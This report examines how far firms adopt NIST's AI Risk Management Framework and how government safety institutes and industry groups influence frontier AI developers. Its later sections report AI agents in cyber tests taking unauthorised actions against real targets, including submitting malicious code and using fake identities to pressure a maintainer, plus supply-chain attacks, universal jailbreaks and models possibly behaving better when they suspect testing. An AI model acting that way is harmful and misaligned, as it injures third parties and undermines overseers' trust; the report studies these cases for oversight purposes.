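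Other surveys that don't ask about the AI RMF find much the same gap. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers people who work in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Only 12% reported a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. ISACA reported separately that 56% did not know how long it would take to stop one after a security incident. The AI RMF's Manage function includes being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. ISACA's question was somewhat stricter because it included regular testing, but a firm that has never tested its shutdown process can't be confident that it can deactivate a system.

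McKinsey scored organisations from 1 (basic practices developed) to 4 (a comprehensive programme in operation). The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Only about 30% reached level 3 in strategy, governance or controls on AI agents. Level 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place. Organisations with someone clearly responsible for AI governance averaged up to 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without. Assigning responsibility is part of the AI RMF's Govern function, so this is some evidence that Govern covers the right practices, although the selection problem applies here too. It isn't evidence that the AI RMF led anyone to adopt them.

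Even the share of firms with any AI policy is uncertain. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations in ISACA's poll had a formal policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 25% had no active policy. Gradient Flow found that 75% had a policy on AI use. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 11% had no responsible-AI policies, down from 24% the year before. A one-page memo telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot might count as a policy in one survey and not in another.

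Surveys find lower figures when they ask about a complete programme. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), conducted with the software company konaAI, covered 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but about 25% had a strong governance framework. In AuditBoard's survey, 25% had a fully implemented AI governance programme. A reasonable guess is that a quarter or less of the organisations in these surveys carry out most of what the AI RMF recommends, and the share among all firms is probably lower.

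Among Gradient Flow's respondents, 36% of small companies had a role or office for AI governance, compared with 62% of large ones. The survey's figures for monitoring AI systems in use are less reliable, because the published summary gives the share of small companies that monitor them as 9% in one place and 29% in another.

A better survey would ask about individual practices first and frameworks afterwards. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries about the measures they had taken against problems such as discrimination, unreliability and loss of privacy. A similar survey that also asked which measures a firm had adopted because of the AI RMF would measure the framework's influence better than any of the figures in the table, though it would still depend on respondents' memories and candour.

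### The Fortune 500 claim

According to a claim circulating online, 40% to 60% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted the AI RMF. Its footnote cites SentinelOne's *What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?*, an explanatory page from a cybersecurity company, but the page doesn't contain that figure or mention a survey. It calls the AI RMF "the most widely adopted AI governance standard in the US" without giving a source. It also advises readers to place themselves on the framework's four "Implementation Tiers", but the AI RMF has no tiers; these belong to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

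No known survey supports the claim. The range may have come from a loose reading of other figures. IAPP's 42% and AuditBoard's 49% both fall inside it, but neither survey was a sample of the Fortune 500. Another possible source is *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), which reports that 57% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed alignment with an outside cybersecurity framework in 2024. That figure does not measure use of the AI RMF.

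The claim may still be roughly right, because very large companies do more about AI governance than others. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the IAPP and the software company Credo AI, draws on a 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. It found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance. Its breakdown by revenue implies that the share was about 56% among organisations with revenue below $100 million and more than 90% among those above $60 billion. But an organisation can work on AI governance without adopting a particular framework, so the claim should not be used as evidence until someone counts the firms that use the NIST framework.

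EY could count the Fortune 100 companies that name the AI RMF in their public filings. It already reads those filings every year, and Niemann's figures come from that review. EY found that 48% of these companies cited AI risk as part of the board's oversight of risk in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 36% listed AI as a separate risk factor in their annual reports. Niemann gives no figure for companies that name the AI RMF. A count would miss some users because, as EY warned in its 2024 analysis, a company may do something it doesn't disclose.

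### Why firms use a framework that nobody requires

AuditBoard attributes the AI RMF's popularity to "strategic upside". It says the framework helps companies prepare for likely regulation, show customers and investors that they are acting responsibly, and clarify internal roles. Some laws also reward firms for following the framework. But much of the pressure to adopt it is commercial, and can affect firms that have no particular interest in NIST.

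Suppose a company sells 200 large employers software for sorting job applications. Before renewing their contracts, the employers send questionnaires asking whether the company keeps an inventory of its AI systems, tests for bias and has a plan for incidents. If the questions all follow the AI RMF, the company can prepare one set of answers and reuse most of it, instead of writing 200 sets to match each employer's wording. The employers can also compare the company with its competitors.

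Large buyers matter most because each can lead many suppliers to adopt the framework. Braidwood, the chief executive of the technology company GLACIS, lists Workday and Google among the companies that have publicly adopted the AI RMF. A government department can have the same effect by naming the framework in a tender. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and a company without its own AI rules may find it easier to accept NIST's list than to argue over the auditor's. Insurers could ask questions similar to an auditor's before pricing a policy, although it is unclear how often they do.

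These routes explain why uptake can spread quickly but remain shallow. A supplier needs a good answer to a customer's questionnaire, and the easiest way to get one is to map its existing procedures to the framework. The supplier has to do more only if the customer asks for test results or inspects the system, which takes the customer time too. Rubinlake's *AI Risk Governance Frameworks Adopter* calls the usual failure "documentation theatre", in which a firm produces the paperwork without changing how its systems work.

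### Why no firm can be certified to the AI RMF

NIST offers no certification for the AI RMF, and the framework would be difficult to certify against. A certifier needs requirements that an organisation either meets or fails, but the AI RMF describes outcomes and lets organisations choose which to pursue and how much risk to accept. Two auditors could disagree about whether the bank with the 14-point gap in loan approvals had managed the risk, and the framework has no criterion for settling the disagreement. NIST could have set minimum requirements, but then fewer organisations could have used the framework, and it would have looked more like regulation, which Congress had not asked for.

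Training companies sell credentials with NIST's name in them, such as the "NIST AI RMF 1.0 Architect" certificate that SentinelOne mentions. The certificate shows that a person has learned about the framework, not that their employer follows it.

A company that wants a certificate can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001. This standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An independent body audits the organisation and can refuse to certify it. According to AgentScout's *AI Governance Week*, a table on NIST's website matches 71 items in the AI RMF to sections of the ISO standard. A firm that organises its work with the AI RMF can therefore reuse much of the evidence in an ISO audit. The online guide *NIST AI RMF* (2026) describes the framework as "read by everyone, audited via other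 frameworks". The description of auditing is fair, but "everyone" is hard to reconcile with the 33% in the Stanford survey.

An ISO certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, but the company could still have an unfair model. The certificate also isn't good evidence of NIST's influence, even if the firm used the crosswalk, because many firms with customers abroad would probably have sought one anyway.

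### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

Supporters of the AI RMF often point to NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework. In May 2017 an executive order required US federal agencies to use the framework to manage their own cyber risks, but it remained voluntary for most private companies. SentinelOne's *Response to NIST AI RFI* recommends that NIST repeat the approach for AI, with a common vocabulary, versions for particular industries and voluntary guidance based on risk.

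Niemann reports that 4% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed alignment with an outside cybersecurity framework in 2019, 57% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. NIST's was the most common, at 64% in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2025), an association for people who work with company boards. These figures count what companies wrote in their filings. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, began requiring public companies to describe how they manage cyber risk. Naming a well-known framework is an easy way to do that, so some of the increase must come from companies writing about what they already did. For the same reason, the 2019 figure almost certainly understates how many companies were using a framework.

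The precedent does show that a voluntary NIST framework can become a standard reference for large American companies, and that this can take a decade. The AI RMF is not yet four years old, so a figure of 33% doesn't mean it has failed. A NIST framework can also become widely used without a general legal duty to adopt it. In ISACA's latest survey on privacy, 45% of respondents used NIST's voluntary Privacy Framework, compared with 51% for the EU's data protection law.

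The Cybersecurity Framework is a worse guide to how thoroughly firms will use the AI RMF than to how many will use it. GAO's reviews found that most federal agencies could not determine how far the sectors they oversaw had adopted the Cybersecurity Framework, so high rates of disclosed use did not show that firms had implemented it thoroughly. Cybersecurity also had many well-understood controls by 2014, and a company can check whether it has encrypted a database much more easily than whether a hiring model is fair.

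The difference in incentives is probably more important. A company that suffers a cyberattack usually bears much of the cost, through lost business, repairs and ransom payments. When a bank wrongly rejects a loan applicant because of a model's error, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who may never learn of the error. Firms therefore have less reason to carry out the expensive parts of the AI RMF unless customers, courts or regulators push them to. An order requiring federal agencies to follow the AI RMF would help with the systems that agencies buy and run, but it would not fix the weak incentives of private lenders and employers.

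### Does using it reduce harm?

The main objection to counting adopters is that no study has shown that the AI RMF reduces harm. If it doesn't, wide adoption could increase harm, because firms might cite the framework instead of fixing their systems, and customers might trust those firms too much.

The closest evidence is about responsible-AI policies in general, not the NIST framework. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 25% of respondents said such policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% the year before. This is weak evidence that the policies work, because only 8% of organisations reported any AI incident in either year. Most respondents who reported a reduction therefore probably had few incidents to reduce. Their policies may have prevented some incidents, but the survey could not confirm this.

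Recorded AI incidents have risen, but this doesn't show that the AI RMF is ineffective, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Among surveyed organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. However, only about 40 organisations in the latest survey reported incidents (8% of about 500), so eight firms could account for the 20-point change. The rise in the database is more substantial, but companies also used AI much more in 2025 and journalists paid it more attention.

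Defenders of the framework can argue that a shared vocabulary has value even if nobody can trace a fall in incidents to it. Engineers, lawyers and executives often mean different things by "risk" or "fairness". If a supplier and its customer both use NIST's terms, they can at least see where they disagree. There is good evidence that the vocabulary has spread. Stanford HAI lists 14 dimensions of responsible AI, such as safety, privacy and explainability, and cites the AI RMF as a reference for 10 of them.

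Agreeing on vocabulary is a coordination problem in Abbott and Snidal's sense, so wide use of NIST's terms is itself a benefit. Using them also requires very little of a firm, since a company can be fluent in the terms and still have no documentation, no tests and no way to switch a system off. The shared vocabulary therefore justifies a fairly inexpensive public document, but it would be a poor reason for a legislature to treat firms that use the AI RMF as safer than firms that don't.

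NIST or a university could get better evidence by recruiting companies about to adopt the framework and helping a random half start a year before the rest. Researchers could then run the same tests for errors and bias on both groups' systems. This would require money and cooperative companies, but it would be much easier than waiting for differences to appear in national incident figures.

### Frontier developers and AI agents

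The AI RMF works best for systems like the loan-scoring model, which an organisation uses for a known purpose and whose results it can measure. It is less suited to frontier models, which millions of people may use for purposes the developer never considered. The developer can still assign responsibility, test the model and monitor it after release, but the AI RMF doesn't give it a threshold for stopping a release, such as how much help the model can provide with building a biological weapon.

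NIST's profile for generative AI fills part of the gap. It names 12 risks, including false information and easier access to knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. It also suggests more than 200 actions, by Braidwood's count. The profile would help a developer that had never considered one of these risks, but the largest developers already employ specialists in most of them. The profile doesn't set thresholds either.

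The framework also does little to make frontier developers show their results. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models from around the end of 2025 and found published scores on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks it tracked for only one, Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers published scores on tests of general ability. Stanford HAI notes that developers also test safety internally, so missing scores don't mean the work wasn't done. A developer could follow the Measure function carefully and keep every result private, because the AI RMF calls for documentation but does not require publication.

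The framework is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails or changing files. Under the Map function, a bank can write down what its loan model is for and whom it affects, but an agent's purpose may change with each instruction, and the people it affects depend on which accounts and tools it can reach. Testing single answers before release also reveals less about an agent, because it may make a small mistake early in a task and build on it for hours. The four functions still make sense for agents, but a firm has to work out for itself what many of the subcategories require.

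Firms are finding it hard to govern AI agents. McKinsey's latest survey covered controls on agents for the first time, and they were among the weakest areas. The most common obstacle to using agents at full scale was security and risk, which 62% of respondents named. AgentScout cites a Deloitte figure that only 21% of enterprises have mature arrangements for governing agents.

NIST has also worked on two relevant profiles. Uinat's *NIST AI RMF Implementation Guide* describes the first, the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST issued as a draft in December 2025. The profile connects AI risks to the Cybersecurity Framework and covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It suits agents fairly well, since an attacker who takes control of an agent can also use whatever the agent has access to. The second profile is for critical infrastructure, such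 as electricity and water. Operators of these services mostly buy their AI systems, so a profile can help them decide what to demand from a supplier, but it can't give them the access they would need to test a model thoroughly.

NIST also faces competition from Singapore's government, which has published a framework specifically for AI agents. The framework had reached version 1.5 by May 2026, according to Rubinlake. It covers limits on what an agent may do, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. A company that wants help with agents today may start with Singapore's framework and add NIST's headings when a customer asks for them.

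## Do government institutes change the models that developers release?

The AI RMF is poorly suited to frontier models, which are the main focus of the AI safety institutes. UK AISI and CAISI have tested dozens of these models, and developers have fixed flaws that the institutes found. The institutes' clearest effect is on the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It is much harder to show that they affect which models are released or when. No developer is known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of an institute's test, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a model that it had not let UK AISI test.

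### How a voluntary test works

The developer and the institute first sign an agreement that sets the terms for working together. CAISI's agreements provide for tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In practice, the developer still decides whether to submit each new model.

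The developer then has to provide access. The public version of a model doesn't reliably show its abilities, because it may refuse requests that it could carry out. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking. To test the safeguards themselves, the institute needs to know how they work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this purpose, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

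Many of UK AISI's cyber tests use a "range", a simulated computer network. Staff give an AI agent a task, such as retrieving protected data, and leave it to work through many steps by itself. They run the task repeatedly because a model may fail once and succeed the next time.

The developer has much control over how long testing can take, since it chooses when to hand over the model and when to release it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order calls for a month of access, but that access is voluntary. A rushed or low-budget test can also give the wrong result. UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears, so a developer could get a reassuring result partly because the testers ran out of time or money.

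The developer and the institute's own government can see test results that the public never sees. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Some of CAISI's evaluations covered advanced models that developers had not released by May 2026, and outsiders can't judge what those tests achieved.

The developer may ignore all of the findings. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements".

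### Which developers take part?

UK AISI works with most of the leading Western developers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director, lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere under their agreements with the British government. Microsoft joined in May 2026, on the same day that NIST announced its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

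NIST said the American agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated, but it did not name those partners. Anthropic and OpenAI were both working with CAISI in September 2025.

| Developer | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement with the UK government; withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Worked with the institute in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Agreement with the UK government; UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 | Worked with the institute in 2025 |
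| Google DeepMind | Agreement and research partnership | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Partnership announced in May 2026 | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| xAI | Not among the partnerships on UK AISI's blog | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| Cohere | Agreement with the UK government | Not named in the May 2026 announcement |

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These totals are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations and CAISI's figure includes assessments after release. Adding them would also count some models twice, such as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the two institutes tested jointly in late 2024, before release.

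The agreements looked less secure in September 2026. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported the refusal. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

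OpenAI still cooperated to some extent. On December 1, UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help. The institute said it expected to test other laboratories' models in future.

Anthropic's first refusal came about five weeks after UK AISI publicly disclosed alarming behaviour by one of the company's models. The disclosure may have prompted the refusal, but Anthropic could also have worried about the security of the institute's systems or wanted to release Mythos 5.1 quickly. The refusal had no obvious legal consequences, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

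### Flaws that developers fixed

The best evidence that institutes change released models concerns safeguards. Beaumont, UK AISI's director, reports that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. He writes that its work with developers led to "concrete mitigations". Both companies also published accounts of working with UK AISI and CAISI to find and repair weaknesses, so the evidence does not come only from the institute.

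Beaumont does not say how many repairs were made, how serious the flaws were or how long the repairs lasted. Repairs to individual flaws may not last long. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Still, repairing a safeguard changes what a developer releases, and the institute helped make that change.

How much credit an institute deserves depends on what the developer would have found by itself. Large developers employ staff and hire outside firms to attack their models. If an institute reports 30 flaws and the developer's staff would have found 20 before release, the institute is responsible for fixing the other ten. It may also have led the developer to fix some of the 20 sooner. A developer could measure this with little effort by keeping a dated list of the flaws its own staff had found and comparing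 it with the institute's list.

An institute with no legal power is likely to have much more success finding flaws and getting them fixed than delaying releases. Developers also want to keep criminals from misusing their products, and a better filter usually costs little compared with the model itself. A delay loses the developer sales and may let a competitor release first.

Anthropic offered Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's results for an earlier model in the family were consistent with restricting access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up from previous frontier models. But nothing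 public shows that the institute's findings led to the restriction, and a company with similar results from its own tests could have made the same decision.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

UK AISI's hardest cyber range is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says the network's design had gone through a security review and had no planted way in. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence, when building its harder ranges.

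GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions, and a member of the public using the normal version should find it much harder to get the same help.

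UK AISI said its findings supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra the rating three months earlier. The company announced the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, and listed the precautions that went with it. These included stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies of the model, monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model had to pass this evaluation before staff could use it.

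OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, gives a different origin for many of these controls. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote that it tightened its controls on training and testing after that incident, and again when it decided that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level.

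The company also had evidence from a private evaluator, Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. OpenAI would have known from these results alone that the model was much better at hacking than the last one.

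Even without UK AISI's December report, OpenAI would therefore very probably have rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and added most of the safeguards. The institute could have given OpenAI useful results privately before September, but OpenAI's launch summary doesn't mention any, and it refers to external testing for jailbreaks without naming an institute. The system card's chapter on resistance to attacks does name an outside tester, the company Gray Swan. It reports that an estimated 8.5% of attacks in Gray Swan's testing succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

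OpenAI could easily have reported any contribution an institute made, since its account of the Hugging Face incident links a particular event to particular changes. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI named the tester, the finding and any resulting change for each outside test, readers could compare developers and see how often institutes made a difference. A card that only names UK AISI or CAISI is evidence that the developer worked with the institute, but not that the work changed the model.

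The December result may have mattered more to potential victims than to OpenAI. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. A bank or hospital has more reason to believe a government test than a developer's description of its own product, because the developer might exaggerate the product's power or understate its dangers.

An earlier UK AISI finding was less favorable to OpenAI. On September 28, the institute reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its tests, the company gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial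 attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Both results can be correct because they come from different tests, and OpenAI had warned that its test covered only two planted services. But without UK AISI, the public would have had a more favorable view of the model. The finding came out 25 days after the release, too late to affect the first version. It could have influenced GPT-6.2 Astra, but the Zero Energy test measures hacking ability, so it can't show whether the newer model is less likely to go beyond its instructions.

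### The July 2026 testing incident

The disclosure that preceded Anthropic's refusal concerned a UK AISI test in late July, which compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

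The most clearly documented change of practice after the incident was at the institute itself, which accepted part of the blame. Some of its instructions had led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits, when it was not. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The institute has since begun to require a reason for granting internet access, monitor runs live and check that its tasks have a legitimate solution. iTnews reported that it also searched around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

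Anthropic changed its practices too. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On August 31, it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described improvements it had made over the previous month.

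UK AISI probably did not cause most of these changes, and Anthropic would likely have tightened its security anyway. On July 30, five days before the institute published its report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later counted four, all in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Anthropic also wrote that it saw two alignment problems in the incidents, motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and that earlier system cards had already described both.

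The UK test did add new evidence about the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's own incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had some reason to treat its targets as imaginary. UK AISI examined that explanation by replaying its own test in a simulated environment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

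Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day, October 23, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This assessment is the best evidence of UK AISI's influence on Anthropic, because the company would have had no such transcripts to study if the institute had not run the test. It shows that the institute influenced Anthropic's research, but not that Anthropic trained a later model differently as a result.

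Newer Claude models attacked less often when the researchers replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being in a test. If the models behave well mainly when they suspect a test, even a cooperative developer and a skilled institute could approve a model that behaves worse once customers are using it.

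### Inspect and DualChem

Institutes can also influence developers by giving them better tests. In 2024, UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so that researchers don't have to build a new testing system for every model. Researchers can use it to write prompts, let a model use tools, hold a conversation over several turns and have another model grade the answers. The institute later added software for running agents in isolated environments, testing cyber skills and analysing transcripts.

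Beaumont calls these the most widely used evaluation tools backed by any government and reports that companies, academics and other governments use them, but he doesn't say how many users they have. Even a large number would mostly show uptake rather than influence, because developers could test models before Inspect existed and would have used other software without it. Inspect plausibly led people to run more tests by making them cheaper and easier to repeat.

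Unlike a pre-release test, Inspect doesn't depend on an agreement. A developer that doesn't give UK AISI access to its model can still run the institute's published tests in private, and a university can run them on any model it can access. But developers can train models on published tests, on purpose or by accident, and the scores then mean little.

By contrast, CAISSI's chemistry test, DualChem, keeps its questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems, developed the test under a research agreement with the institute. The government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. It measures how much a model could help a novice and whether the model's safeguards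 respond sensibly to the risk.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

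A developer could use this result to retrain a model, which would count as influence. So far, Scale presents DualChem as a tool for the government, and FedScoop reports no change to any model. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark 20 months later, after developers had replaced most of their leading models. A test of chemical knowledge can still be useful for newer models, but a process this slow won't keep up with new dangers.

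### Models that anyone can download

Institutes don't need a developer's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release on June 16, 2026, and by then no one could restrict access to it.

UK AISI also evaluated GLM-5.2. It found that on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The British result is a useful check on CAISI's work, because CAISI is also charged with ensuring American dominance of international standards, which gives it some interest in finding fault with Chinese competitors. The two institutes have since published a joint assessment of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, which also trailed the leading American models on cyber ability.

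These assessments can do little to change the model itself. Z.ai could improve the next version, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An assessment is more likely to influence governments deciding how worried to be, or people choosing a model, such as a company that rejects GLM-5.2 because of CAISI's findings.

The gap also makes tests of closed models more valuable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027, and its users could remove the safeguards. The gap could widen or shrink, but UK AISI's tests of models with safeguards switched off give defenders some warning of the abilities that will soon be available to everyone.

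### Can an institute that depends on access be tough?

Critics of voluntary testing can argue that an institute won't be tough on companies whose cooperation it needs. A developer that dislikes a finding can withhold its next model from testing. The staff know this, so they may soften a report, delay it or leave the worst parts out. In September 2026 Anthropic did withhold a model and the institute could not prevent its release, which supports the first half of the argument.

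There is less evidence for the second half. UK AISI described the July incident in detail that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. After Anthropic's refusal, it published the critical finding about GPT-6 Astra and the investigation into Mythos 5. An institute trying hard to please developers would be unlikely to do this. But outsiders can't see the reports an institute chose not to publish, so these examples don't rule out that it was gentler in other cases.

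Defenders of the arrangement argue, partly correctly, that access produces findings that outsiders could not make. An outsider can't ordinarily test GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, or study the non-public details of how Anthropic blocks dangerous requests. UK AISI has also tested the internal monitors, normally closed to outsiders, that frontier companies use to catch misbehaving models. A tougher institute that developers refused to let in would have missed the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed.

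Private evaluators also get this kind of access. Irregular and Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, signed an agreement with Anthropic to review the company's own incidents over eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI itself planned to have METR review the July incident. If the institutes closed, private evaluators would probably take over much of their work, so the institutes deserve credit only for what those evaluators would have missed.

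Governments have some advantages that METR lacks. CAISI can test models in classified settings and compare their answers with secret government information about weapons. UK AISI can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and brief ministers who can propose laws. These advantages are greatest for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and much smaller for questions such as whether an agent deceives its users.

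Private evaluators also depend on the developer, because they need its permission to test a model, and those that charge need its money too. A choice of several evaluators may even strengthen the developer's position, because it can turn away the one it finds most difficult and still truthfully say that outsiders have tested its model.

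## Do industry consortia change what their members do?

The members of a developer consortium own the models, so it doesn't have UK AISI's problem of getting access to them. But the members also write the consortium's rules and can leave. Companies in these groups publish safety documents and run tests, but there is very little evidence that the groups are the reason, and the clearest changes followed a government deadline.

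### What the Frontier Model Forum gives its members

The Frontier Model Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. It pursues them mainly through technical reports, research grants and a March 2025 information-sharing agreement.

One of the Forum's technical reports covers frontier capability assessments, the tests developers use to find out whether a model could act dangerously by itself or help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The Forum presents the report as an overview of "emerging industry practices". A member that already runs these tests could agree with the whole report without changing what it does. The report is probably more useful to a developer with a new safety team, but few members can be in that position because firms need a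 record of attention to safety to join the Forum.

The research grants can change what outside researchers study, but they affect a member's conduct only if the member uses the results.

The information-sharing agreement is more likely to change what members do, because it gives them something they can't easily get alone. If one developer discovers a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models, a warning could let those competitors fix the flaw weeks before criminals find it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that companies that swap safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a government or private body as an intermediary. If so, some of the sharing would not have happened without the Forum or a similar body.

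It is unclear whether members act on the warnings, since none has publicly credited a particular fix to a warning from the Forum. Secrecy is reasonable until a flaw is fixed, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent each year, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took. Those figures would be better evidence of its influence than its technical reports are.

### Safety frameworks inside and outside the Forum

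A developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and what the developer would do if a model had them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later.

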